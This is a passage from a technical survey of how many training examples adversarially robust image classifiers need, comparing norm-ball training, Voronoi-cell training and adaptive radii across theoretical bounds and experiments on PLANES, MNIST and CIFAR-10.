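MNIST images are almost black and white, so the Bernoulli model predicts that thresholding will help. Replacing the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. At a radius of 0.1, this layer alone brought the network close to the best robust accuracy then known. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference.

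The curves describe the networks and training methods of 2018, so they don't show how many images the best possible learner would need. They also show that the perturbation set used in training matters in practice. The network trained with the largest radius was the most robust at almost every test radius, even when the test radius was smaller. This is consistent with the lower bound, because a network may need many more examples than the minimum, and better training can then reduce the excess.

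### A smaller evaluation adversary

Schmidt and colleagues left open how sample complexity depends on the perturbation set used for evaluation. A heuristic extension of their Gaussian model, which is not one of their results, gives a rough idea. Suppose the evaluation adversary may change only k coordinates, each by up to ε, and everyone knows which ones they are. This adversary resembles a manifold-based one because it can move in only a few directions, although real manifolds do not line up with coordinates.

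For the averaging classifier, the adversary now lowers the score by ε times the sum of only k absolute weights. That is about 0.8εσk/√n, and it must again be less than d. Solving for n gives

$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^2,$$

which is proportional to ε²√d·(k/d)² when σ grows as d^(1/4). The result can fall below 1, but the classifier needs at least one example to learn anything, so one is the floor. With 100 million dimensions, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, the numbers are as follows. The last column allows for the random variation in clean scores, which the formula ignores.

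| Share of coordinates the adversary may alter | Examples from the formula | Examples for robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 117 |
| Half | 25 | 32 |
| One tenth | 1 | 3 |
| One hundredth | 1 (the floor) | 1 |

A learner can do better than this by ignoring the coordinates the adversary controls. If half the coordinates are vulnerable, a classifier that uses only the other half has an error of about 0.2% after one example, with or without an attack. The formula therefore applies to the averaging classifier and is not a lower bound for every learner.

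The saving comes entirely from changing the evaluation adversary. If training perturbs a tenth of the coordinates but the evaluation adversary can alter all of them, the original lower bound still applies, and every learner given four examples has at least 48% robust error. A paper that changes the perturbation set in both training and evaluation may therefore report a saving that does not come from better training.

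Whether a smaller perturbation set is appropriate depends on the threat. Schmidt and colleagues argue that any reasonable definition of an imperceptible change should include all small L-infinity perturbations. They consider a smaller, lower-dimensional set more suitable for accidental changes, such as slight rotations.

### Classes with a gap between them

The Gaussian classes overlap, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume a gap between classes. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study linear classifiers on data with such a gap. They assume that some linear classifier makes no errors even when an adversary can move every input by r. The best clean and robust errors are then both zero, so any difference in sample complexity comes from the difficulty of finding the right classifier.

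A gap between the classes does not always remove robust learning's need for extra examples. For every learner and every number n of training examples, there is a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. On the same distributions, a maximum-margin classifier has an expected clean error of at most a constant divided by n, so robust learning needs about d times as many examples to reach a given error. The result holds for the L2 and L-infinity norms, among others.

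The difficulty arises when r is the largest radius for which a robust classifier exists. If two groups of points in the plane have straight edges facing each other, exactly 2r apart, many lines separate the groups, so a clean classifier is easy to find. Only the line halfway between the edges stays at least r away from every point, and to locate it the learner needs examples close to the edges. In d dimensions, the number of such examples it needs grows with d.

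The dependence on d disappears when there is room to spare. The robust margin is the distance that remains between the boundary and the data after every data point has grown into a ball of radius r. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use an adversarial version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. For every training example it finds the worst point in the ball, and if the current classifier gets that point wrong, it adds the point, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The expected robust error is at most a constant times

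$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\text{diameter of the enlarged data}}{\text{robust margin}}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the data have a diameter of 10 and lie at least 1 from the best boundary, both in the L2 norm. With r = 0, the squared ratio of diameter to margin is 100. With r = 0.5, the enlarged data have a diameter of 11 and a robust margin of 0.5, so the squared ratio is 484. With r = 0.9, it is about 13,900. By this bound, protection at half the available distance takes about five times as many examples as clean accuracy, and protection at 90% takes about 140 times as many. The bound goes to infinity as r approaches 1, which is where the lower bound of d/n applies.

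Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a similar ratio in a more complicated model. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* studies a simplified transformer on images made of one patch of signal and several of noise. With enough examples for the given strength of signal and noise, the clean error is at most exp(−A) and the robust error is at most exp(−A(1 − τ/s)²), where A grows with the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the perturbation radius and s is the strength of the signal. If τ is half of s, the exponent falls to a quarter of its clean value, so a clean bound of 0.01% corresponds to a robust bound of 10%. The data and the radius again determine the guarantee, but because it is an upper bound, it doesn't rule out that a different training method could do better.

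### Bounds for any known perturbation set

The results so far concern particular distributions. PAC (probably approximately correct) learning is about how many examples are enough for every distribution, given a fixed class of models. In the robust version, the learner is also given the perturbation set U(x) in advance.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for every such U. "Improperly" means that the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class. Their upper bound on the number of examples was sometimes exponential in the VC dimension, so some perturbation sets might still have needed far more examples than others. Montasser later ruled this out by bounding the robust error of the vote among many robustly trained models. For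 a class of VC dimension v, the error is at most a constant times v/n, plus a small term for the chance of failure, whatever the size and shape of U. This also removes the extra factor of log K in earlier bounds for sets of at most K altered inputs.

Voting helps because different models can fail at different points. Suppose each input has 1,000 possible perturbations, and each trained model misclassifies exactly one of them, chosen at random. Every model has a robust error of 100%, because an adversary can always find the perturbation it misclassifies. But each perturbation fools only about one model in a thousand, so a majority vote among enough models classifies all 1,000 correctly. Montasser proves a general version of this for robustly trained models, showing that the average share of models fooled by the most damaging perturbation shrinks roughly as v/n.

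The choice of U still matters under these theorems. The bound of v/n assumes that some model in the class has no robust errors, which becomes less likely as U grows. Without that assumption, the learner is only guaranteed to come close to the best robust error in the class, and a larger U makes that error worse. The theorem also assumes that U is fixed before the training examples are drawn, so it does not directly cover robustness to perturbations within Voronoi cells, which change with the training set.

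The linear bound is a worst-case result, so it is also compatible with the √d gap of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d. In the Gaussian model, clean learning needs one example and robust learning needs on the order of √d, and both counts are below that dimension.

The answer changes if the correct label of an altered input is its own true label, instead of the label of the original. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) uses this definition to study monotone conjunctions, which are rules about strings of bits such as "bits 1, 4 and 7 are all 1". Learning them robustly takes at least on the order of 2^b examples, where b is the number of bits the adversary may flip, so each extra bit doubles this lower bound. A random string rarely satisfies a long conjunction, so random examples reveal little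 about the rule, but an adversary can flip bits until a string satisfies it.

### Comparison with a slightly larger ball

The robust margin makes learning easier by leaving a gap between the evaluation radius and the limit of what is possible. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) build similar slack into the definition of success. The evaluation adversary still uses balls of radius r, but the learner's error only has to come close to the best error any model in the class can achieve against balls of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. For example, if r = 8/255 and γ = 0.25, the learner's error at 8/255 has to nearly match the best model's error at 10/255. They justify this by noting that the exact radius is usually somewhat arbitrary.

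A simple method replaces each training example with random nearby points, trains an ordinary classifier on them, and labels each new input by a majority vote over the points around it. Ashtiani and colleagues show that this method can fail without tolerance. With tolerance, it succeeds if some model has no errors at the larger radius, but the guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to v(1 + 1/γ)^O(d), where d is the dimension of the input. At γ = 0.1 the term in brackets is 11, so the guarantee is useless for images, which have many dimensions.

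Their second, more complicated method needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension, the VC dimension and log(1 + 1/γ), up to logarithmic factors. At the time, this was an exponential improvement in the VC dimension over the best bound without tolerance. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) continued this line of work, but Montasser's bound of order v/n has since eliminated the dependence on both the dimension and γ. Tolerance therefore no longer has a proven advantage in sample complexity for general classes. It still lets an ordinary learner use random perturbations instead of searching for adversarial examples, at least in low dimensions.

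The ball learner used the same kind of slack when it trained with radius r to obtain robustness at the smaller radius ε.

### More data and the loss of clean accuracy

Even if robust learning needs more examples, a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models' accuracy on unperturbed test data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for Gaussian and Bernoulli data under L-infinity attacks, and identified when, if ever, the gap begins to narrow. Their experiments with linear regression showed the same effect. The title of a 2020 follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, summarises the range of outcomes: more data "can help, double descend, or hurt generalization".

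A Gaussian model shows why the difference can widen. It has σ = 1, and one coordinate of μ is 1 while a hundred others are 0.2. With unlimited data, the best ordinary classifier uses all the coordinates and has a clean error of 1.3%. But an adversary with a radius of 0.25 can flip the sign of each weak coordinate's mean, which gives this classifier a robust error of 54%. The most robust linear classifier ignores the weak coordinates and has a robust error of 23% and a clean error of 16%.

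The two models' clean errors are equal with no data, when both guess, and differ by nearly 15 percentage points with unlimited data, so more data must widen the gap at some stage. In this example, the loss of clean accuracy comes from the evaluation radius and the distribution, and neither a larger training set nor better use of the same examples can recover it without giving up robustness. If changing the perturbation set used in training raises clean accuracy to 98.7%, the resulting classifier must be close to the ordinary one.

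### Why the coverage theorems also hold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not contradict the Gaussian lower bound, because they concern different data. A Gaussian cloud fills the whole input space, so its intrinsic dimension is d and its codimension is zero. There are therefore no directions off the data manifold for balls to cover inefficiently. The clouds also overlap, leaving no gap between the classes, so the reach is zero and the coverage theorems do not apply at any positive radius.

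The two parallel sheets are the opposite case, with a gap between the classes and any number of extra dimensions. The Gaussian lower bound does not apply to them, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result for well-separated data does, and its error bound does not depend on the codimension. This is consistent with the earlier observation that a maximum-margin classifier needs only two well-placed examples to separate the sheets.

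The theorems also use different definitions of success. The coverage counts are for zero errors in the tubular neighbourhood, while the Gaussian counts are for a robust error of at most 1%. A perturbation set that follows the data could therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed by a learner that covers the sheets inefficiently, but would save almost none on Gaussian data, where simple averaging already needs close to the minimum.

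## Whether networks trained on balls behave as the proof assumes

The coverage theorem concerns an idealised ball learner, which labels every point in the balls correctly and may mislabel any point outside them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained real networks on norm balls and on perturbation sets based on Voronoi cells. Voronoi training gave more robust networks on PLANES and MNIST. But the ball-trained networks were far more robust than the theorem guarantees, so the experiments do not confirm its estimate of how many extra examples training on balls requires.

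### Training with Voronoi constraints

The method keeps the min-max objective and replaces the ball around each training example x with a region bounded by examples of other classes. In the L2 norm, an altered input x′ is at least as close to x as to another example z when ‖x′ − x‖² ≤ ‖x′ − z‖². Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖x′‖² gives

$$2(z-x)\cdot x' \le \|z\|^2-\|x\|^2 .$$

This inequality is linear in x′, so its boundary is flat and lies halfway between x and z. The adversary runs PGD as before, but when a step crosses a boundary, it moves the input to the nearest point that satisfies every inequality. Finding that point means solving a quadratic program, for which efficient solvers exist.

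In other norms the walls can bend, and the cell may not be convex. Take the L-infinity norm and training examples at (0, 0) and (2, 1). The points (1, 1) and (2, −1) both belong to the cell of (0, 0), because each is equally far from the two examples. The point halfway between them, (1.5, 0), is 1.5 from (0, 0) but only 1 from (2, 1), so it is outside the cell. Projection onto such a cell is difficult, so instead of projecting, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell have the adversary take gradient steps from x and stop at the first step that would break a constraint. This is fast, but the search cannot move along a wall towards a point with a higher loss.

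A full Voronoi cell has one constraint for every other training example, or 49,999 for CIFAR-10. The method uses only the 10 examples nearest to x from each of the other classes, which gives 90 constraints when there are ten classes. It uses none from x's own class, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell see no benefit in keeping the adversary out of regions that should have the same label as x.

The resulting set is larger than the Voronoi cell. Suppose one class has examples at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and another has examples at (0, 2) and (1, 2), with distances in L2. The Voronoi cell of (0, 0) extends 0.5 to the right and 1 upwards. Without the constraint from (1, 0), an adversary starting from (0, 0) can also reach (1, 0.7), which is directly above the other example of its class. The set is unbounded below and to the left. It therefore has no fixed radius, since it extends at most halfway towards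 any example that supplies a constraint but may extend much further in other directions.

Dropping the same-class constraints does not create contradictory labels, because if a point is closer to x than to every example of another class, its nearest training example must have the same label as x. A network that labelled all these sets correctly would agree with nearest neighbour everywhere except at ties. Voronoi training in effect trains a network to reproduce nearest neighbour's predictions, so any reduction in the number of examples needed has to come from nearest neighbour's own advantage over balls. The network would also be sensitive to mislabelled examples, as nearest neighbour is.

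### Results on PLANES, MNIST and CIFAR-10

For PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and averaged the results over 20 training runs. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the architectures of Mądry and colleagues and compared their networks with that group's published networks. They attacked every network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats that step with a smaller step size. At each radius they kept the lower of the two accuracies.

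They summarise each network by the normalised area under the curve (NAUC), which is its accuracy averaged over all radii from 0 to the largest one tested:

$$\text{NAUC}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

A score of 1 means no errors at any radius tested. The score depends on the largest radius tested. A network that is always right at radii up to 0.3 and always wrong beyond that scores 0.6 if the tests stop at 0.5, and 0.3 if they stop at 1.

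| Data | NAUC, trained on balls | NAUC, Voronoi training |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, balls of radius 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, balls of radius 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On PLANES, Voronoi training raised average accuracy by 5 percentage points in both codimensions. This removed most of the remaining errors in codimension 10 and a little over a third in codimension 500. Nearest neighbour made no errors on the same data, so the Voronoi-trained network still did not closely match it in codimension 500.

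The MNIST result looks stronger, but the Voronoi-trained network was also trained on larger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues trained their network at a radius of 0.3, and up to that radius the two networks were almost equally robust. At 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network kept 76.3% accuracy and the other kept 2.6%. In any norm, the Voronoi set around an example x contains a ball whose radius is half the distance from x to the nearest example of another class. Two MNIST digits of different classes usually have some pixel that is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other, so their L-infinity distance is close to 1 and the ball's radius is close to 0.5.

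Khoury and Hadfield-Menell partly tested this explanation by training on balls of radius 0.4. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the network was much less robust below 0.3 than the published one. After 150 epochs, its NAUC was 0.76. It was more accurate than the published network between 0.3 and 0.4 and somewhat less accurate below 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 0.4. The larger ball closed 0.09 of the 0.14 gap in NAUC without any Voronoi cells. The remaining 0.05 could come from the shape of the cells or from how far they extend beyond 0.4.

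On CIFAR-10, ball training and Voronoi training scored equally, but Voronoi training lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy at larger radii. Ball training might therefore suit someone who cares only about small perturbations, while Voronoi training might suit someone who expects large ones.

### What the experiments measured about sample size

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only one training-set size for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they compared the robustness of Voronoi and ball training on the same images. The results do not show how many fewer images Voronoi training would need to match ball training, or whether that reduction grows with the intrinsic dimension as the theorem predicts.

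They varied the sample size on PLANES only for ball training, using grids of 450, 1,682 and 6,498 examples. Denser grids made the network more robust in low codimension, but even the densest grid brought only a small improvement in high codimension. They see this as support for the argument that balls are inefficient in high codimension.

The coverage theorem does not predict this pattern. With 6,498 examples, it guarantees that a network that labels every ball correctly is robust up to a radius of 0.97 in any codimension. If the trained network fails at a smaller radius, it must be making errors inside its own balls, where the training adversary could already search. Such errors come from imperfect training, not from gaps between the balls. Running the same three grids with Voronoi training would have shown whether that method has the same difficulty.

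### Correct labels outside the balls

On PLANES with 450 examples, the ball learner has no guarantee once an adversary lifts a test example off its sheet, so a network that behaved like the worst ball learner would have a NAUC of 0. The trained networks had NAUCs of 0.94 and 0.87. They extrapolated, labeling most points correctly in regions that no training ball covered.

One possible reason is that each hidden unit applies the same weights to every input, so a weight reduction learned inside one ball also makes the network less sensitive outside it. In PLANES with codimension 500, 499 of the 502 coordinates are zero in every training example. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the coordinate it multiplies, so ordinary training leaves the weights on these empty coordinates at their random starting values unless a separate penalty shrinks them. An adversary can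 exploit those weights. Adversarial examples have non-zero values in the same coordinates, so adversarial training can reduce the weights.

The effect of training on balls is easier to prove for linear classifiers. On the two sheets, a linear classifier that correctly labels the balls of radius 1 around one facing pair of examples must have the maximum-margin plane halfway between the sheets as its boundary. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that gradient-based adversarial training finds a linear boundary with a large margin in a polynomial number of steps, while ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. This result is about training steps rather than examples, and deep networks have no comparable guarantee. Still, it shows that adversarial training can favour boundaries far from the data over the arbitrary ones that the coverage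 theorem permits.

On real images, ball-trained networks can lose robustness far from the training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured how far each test image was from its nearest training images, using features computed by a neural network because pixel distances are a poor guide to similarity. They then attacked the ball-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Most MNIST test images were close to the training data, and the network was robust on them. On CIFAR-10, robustness fell as the distance grew, and about half the test images were in what they call blind spots, where small perturbations easily fooled the network.

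Slightly changing the contrast of MNIST digits or adding a faint grey background also created blind spots. The network still classified the changed digits correctly, but small perturbations of them now fooled it. It therefore remained accurate further from the training data than it remained robust. This supports the idea that robustness depends on how well the training data covers the inputs, although distant CIFAR-10 images may also be harder for other reasons. The comparison included no Voronoi-trained networks, so it does not show that a different perturbation set would remove the blind spots.

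### Weak attacks and missing replications

FGSM and BIM give only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. Both start at the original input and follow the gradient, so if training has made the gradient near the data misleading, they can miss adversarial examples that another search would find.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had found in earlier work that measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. A network trained on PLANES with PGD withstood PGD at test time but was less robust to FGSM and BIM. Their PGD attack depended on the size of the gradient, which was close to zero around the sheets, while the other two attacks used only its direction. They had also devised an attack that needs no gradients. It projects each of the other test images onto the ball around the image under attack and checks whether any of the resulting points changes the network's classification. The Voronoi experiments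 include neither this attack nor PGD.

Another of their earlier MNIST tests shows how large the error can be. They made adversarial examples against a ball-trained network at an L-infinity radius of 0.5, and nearest neighbour classified 78% of them correctly, but an attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled it. No classifier can have 78% robust accuracy at that radius, because an adversary who can change every pixel by half its range can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier has to give that image a single label, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

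The robustness of a nearest neighbour classifier in the L2 norm can, in principle, be tested exactly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) explains that the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer is the distance from the input to the closest Voronoi cell with a different label. Neural networks have no such simple description, so confidence in their robustness depends on the strength of the attacks used to test them.

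The 76.3% at a radius of 0.4 is not impossible in the same way, since a black pixel raised by 0.4 is still darker than a white one lowered by 0.4. It needs confirmation with stronger attacks, but nobody appears to have published such confirmation or an independent replication of the method. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) describes Voronoi training only as a defence "claiming to result in more robust models".

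### The Voronoi-epsilon adversary

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used Voronoi cells for training and norm balls for evaluation. In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde used the cells for evaluation. Their adversary may move an example x to any point in x's Voronoi cell that is within ε of x.

The paper illustrates the purpose of its new measure with two points of different classes, at (1, 1) and (2, 1). With ε = 1, each point lies in the ball around the other, so a classifier that labels one whole ball correctly must misclassify the other point. The Voronoi-epsilon adversary cannot cross the line halfway between the points, so a classifier with its boundary on that line scores 100% on the new measure. When ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the balls lie inside the Voronoi cells and the new measure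 equals ordinary robust accuracy.

As ε grows without limit, each example's perturbation set grows to its entire Voronoi cell. Kim and colleagues prove that nearest neighbour then has the highest possible robust accuracy on the training data, and that any classifier that matches it can differ from it only on the boundaries between cells. This is because the cells cover the whole space apart from their boundaries, and a perfect score requires giving every point in a cell the label of the example inside it, as nearest neighbour does.

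This result covers only the training data, and Kim and colleagues don't analyse generalisation. If the training labels were random, nearest neighbour would still score 100% on this measure but would be useless on new examples. The theorem therefore has no implications for sample complexity.

The measure also makes it hard to compare training sets of different sizes, because the cells shrink as examples are added. On PLANES, a cell extends about 0.71 along the sheet in each grid direction with 450 examples and about 0.18 with 6,498. If the training examples define the cells, a network trained on more data faces a weaker adversary and may score higher without being more robust. A fair comparison would use cells computed from one fixed set of examples.

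### Neighbourhood-preserving robustness

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) avoids this problem by defining regions from the data distribution. It starts from the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the highest possible accuracy because it gives each input its more likely label. This classifier is undefined where no data occur, so the paper gives each point there the label of the closest input that can occur.

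The neighbourhood-preserving region V(x) contains every point that is closer to x than to any possible input whose more likely label is different or tied. Without the limit of 10 examples per class, the set that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use in training would approach this region given unlimited examples and no label noise. The extended classifier is robust on V(x) and as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier, so robustness on these regions need not reduce accuracy when the distribution is known. No classifier with that accuracy can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input.

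A finite training set cannot locate the edges of these regions exactly, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shrink them by a factor κ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\kappa}(x)=\{x' : \text{distance}(x',x)<\kappa\cdot\text{distance}(x',\text{inputs of other labels})\}.$$

On the two parallel sheets, a point at height h directly above x is inside the region when h < κ(2 − h), which simplifies to h < 2κ/(1 + κ). The region reaches height 0.67 for κ = 0.5 and 0.95 for κ = 0.9, and approaches the decision axis at height 1 as κ approaches 1.

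They call a learner neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and every κ below 1, its robust accuracy on the shrunken regions approaches the best possible accuracy as the training set grows. They prove this for nearest-neighbour voting when the number of voters k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n, the number of training examples. For ordinary accuracy, k can grow more slowly than log n, as long as it grows without limit. They also give a distribution on which the vote never becomes neighbourhood consistent if k is of order log n or smaller.

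The extra voters are necessary because one neighbourhood that gives the wrong answer can make a whole region fail. Suppose 20% of training labels are wrong and a region spans 100 neighbourhoods that vote independently. With 5 voters each, a neighbourhood gives the wrong answer 5.8% of the time. That may be acceptable for clean accuracy, but the chance that all 100 are right is only about 0.3%. With 25 voters each, that chance rises to about 96%. The voters also have to be close to the point they label, so a learner needs more examples in the same area.

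The consistency theorem guarantees that a large enough training set exists, but does not give its size. That size can depend on the distribution, κ and the required accuracy, and the theorem gives no bound that holds for all distributions. It therefore cannot show that these regions need fewer examples than norm balls. The theorem applies to nearest-neighbour votes and certain kernel classifiers, which weight training examples by distance, but not to neural networks.

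Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ran a small experiment on overlaid circles of different sizes with 20% label noise, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. They searched a grid of points in each region for errors, with the region size κ set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With a kernel that met the theorem's conditions, robust accuracy approached 80% at all three values, but more slowly for larger κ. A kernel that violated the conditions had good clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy did not converge and was worse at larger κ. Each result averages only three trials of 20 test points, so the curves are rough. The results suggest that larger data-dependent regions need more examples, but the experiment did not include a learner trained on norm balls, so it does not show whether data-dependent regions need fewer examples than balls.

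## Whether a fixed radius asks for wrong labels

The coverage argument is about the shape of norm balls. A separate objection is about their size:

1. A ball of fixed radius around one example can reach inputs whose true class is different.
2. Adversarial training then makes the model fit false labels, or two contradictory labels for the same input.
3. Learning from false labels takes more examples.
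4. The radius should therefore vary, so that each ball stops before the true class changes.

In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue for a radius that adapts to the data in this way. Varying the radius can help only if the classes are closer together in some places than in others. It would not help with the two parallel sheets if both carry the same grid, because every example is then 2 away from the nearest example of the other class, and one radius suits them all.

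### Four examples on a line

Suppose class A has examples at 0 and 20 on a line, and class B has examples at 1 and 10. The classes are 1 apart on the left and 10 apart on the right.

With a fixed radius of 4, the ball around 0 runs from −4 to 4 and the ball around 1 from −3 to 5. Each ball contains the other's center, as in the two-point example of Kim and colleagues, so no model can label both balls correctly. The most robust model gets three of the four examples right, with or without an attack. A model that separates 0 from 1 gets all four right on clean data but only two under attack.

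A fixed radius of 0.5 removes the conflict, because the balls around 0 and 1 then only touch. But the boundary between 10 and 20 can lie anywhere from 10.5 to 19.5. If it lies at 10.5, a perturbation of just over 0.5 changes the predicted label of the example at 10, although the nearest example of class A is 10 away.

If each example instead has a radius of half its distance to the nearest example of the other class, the radii are 0.5, 0.5, 5 and 5, and the balls fix the boundaries at 0.5 and 15. This saves examples, because covering the stretch from 5 to 15 takes one ball of radius 5 or at least ten of radius 0.5. For hypercubes in k dimensions, the ratio is 10ᵏ. The saving is for robustness to perturbations within these variable radii. An evaluation adversary with a fixed radius of 4 still fools this model at 0 and 1, so the model's robust accuracy is 50%, compared with 75% for the model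 trained at that radius.

The saving also depends on everything between 5 and 15 belonging to class B. If class A has an unseen example at 12, the large ball gives it the wrong label. The distance to the nearest example of another class can only shrink as the training set grows, so this rule produces the largest radii when data are scarcest.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the first premise on image datasets by measuring the L-infinity distance from each training image to the closest training image of a different class. Balls around images of different classes can overlap only if their radius is more than half the smallest such distance.

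| Data | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure excludes three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, has a similar handful. Apart from these, no two training balls of different classes overlap at the usual radius, so contradictory labels cannot explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on these datasets. Contradictory labels can arise at larger radii, as when Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained an MNIST network on balls of radius 0.4. This is above the limit of 0.369, so the balls around the closest digits from different classes overlapped.

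Two identical images with different labels conflict at every radius, but such pairs are rare. *OCCAM* (2024) reports none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100 and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet. This check cannot detect a mislabelled image that has no duplicate. Some other datasets are less well separated. Of the 13 examined in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), eight had fully separated classes, but two reached that only after 21% and 32% of their points were removed.

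Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be both robust and accurate when the classes are separated. Their proof uses the decision axis as the boundary. It assumes that the location of each class is known, so it does not show how many examples are needed to learn the boundary. They attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to training methods that generalise poorly.

Another result suggests that accuracy starts to fall at radii far too small for balls of different classes to meet. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest at a training radius below a fifth of the limit implied by class separation.

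### Images with no recognisable object

A label can be wrong even if the ball contains no example of another class, because the ball might contain an image so altered that people can't tell what it shows. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for such images by blending real ones. For each CIFAR-10 training image and each other class, they took the 3,072 nearest images from that class, one for each input dimension, and found the weighted average closest to the original image.

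The smallest L2 distance from any image to such a blend was 0.578, while half the smallest distance between classes was 1.375. Most of the blends within 1.375 of their originals looked like strongly blurred versions of them, with no clearly recognisable object. Kienitz and colleagues regard training on these blends under the original label as label noise and conclude that class separation overstates the largest safe radius.

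The usual L2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, below 0.578. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the closest blends were farther away than half the distance between classes. The paper gives two values for SVHN, 0.255 and 0.525, so it is unclear whether a radius of 0.5 would be safe there. The method covers only blends, so an unrecognisable image of another kind could be closer.

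For the L-infinity norm, Kienitz and colleagues calculate that changing 340 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it more than 0.578 in the L2 norm. A change of that size would make the image unrecognisable only if it also pointed towards a blend. Tests with human viewers, discussed later with scaling laws, address this more directly.

### What false labels cost

The third premise is true of random label errors. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, flipping a share η of the training labels multiplies the number of examples that the averaging classifier needs by about

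$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a learner needs about 2.8 times as many examples. But Kienitz and colleagues found only 132 blends within 1.375 of their originals on CIFAR-10. These would affect at most 0.26% of the training set, if each belonged to a different image, and flipping that share of labels would raise the number of examples needed by about 1%. This estimate is rough, because an adversary searches for the worst point in each ball and could find false labels more often than chance would. Kienitz and colleagues measured no effect on generalisation when they added the blends to the training set.

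They then added a larger group of 26,608 blends. Each blend's distance from its original image was less than half the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour in another class. On CIFAR-10, giving these blends the original images' labels, which are doubtful, lowered clean test accuracy but raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0%. Giving them the labels of the images blended into the originals raised clean accuracy. On SVHN, both choices lowered clean accuracy. The experiment did not measure whether the doubtful labels increased the number of examples needed for robustness.

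The 26,608 blends are also a problem for the proposed remedy, which sets each example's radius to half the distance to the nearest example of another class, as in the example on the line. On CIFAR-10, balls with these radii contain all 26,608 blends, whereas balls with a fixed radius of 1.375 contain 132 and balls with the usual radius of 0.5 contain none. The variable radii prevent contradictory labels, but they can put far more ambiguous images inside the balls.

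### The adaptive robust loss

Chowdhury and Urner define the ideal radius by the data distribution instead of the training examples. They start from the same extended Bayes optimal classifier that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use for their neighbourhood-preserving regions. Let B*(x) be the largest ball around x to which this classifier gives a single label, and let B_h(x) be the same for a trained model h. The adaptive robust loss is

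$$\ell(h,x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } h(x)=y \text{ and } B^*(x)\subseteq B_h(x),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A model therefore has to be correct at x and at least as robust there as the Bayes optimal classifier. Nobody can compute this loss from data alone, because it depends on the unknown distribution. As a substitute, Chowdhury and Urner use a ball of radius cρ(x) around each training example, where ρ(x) is the distance to the nearest example with a different label. Balls with different labels cannot overlap if c is at most 1/2.

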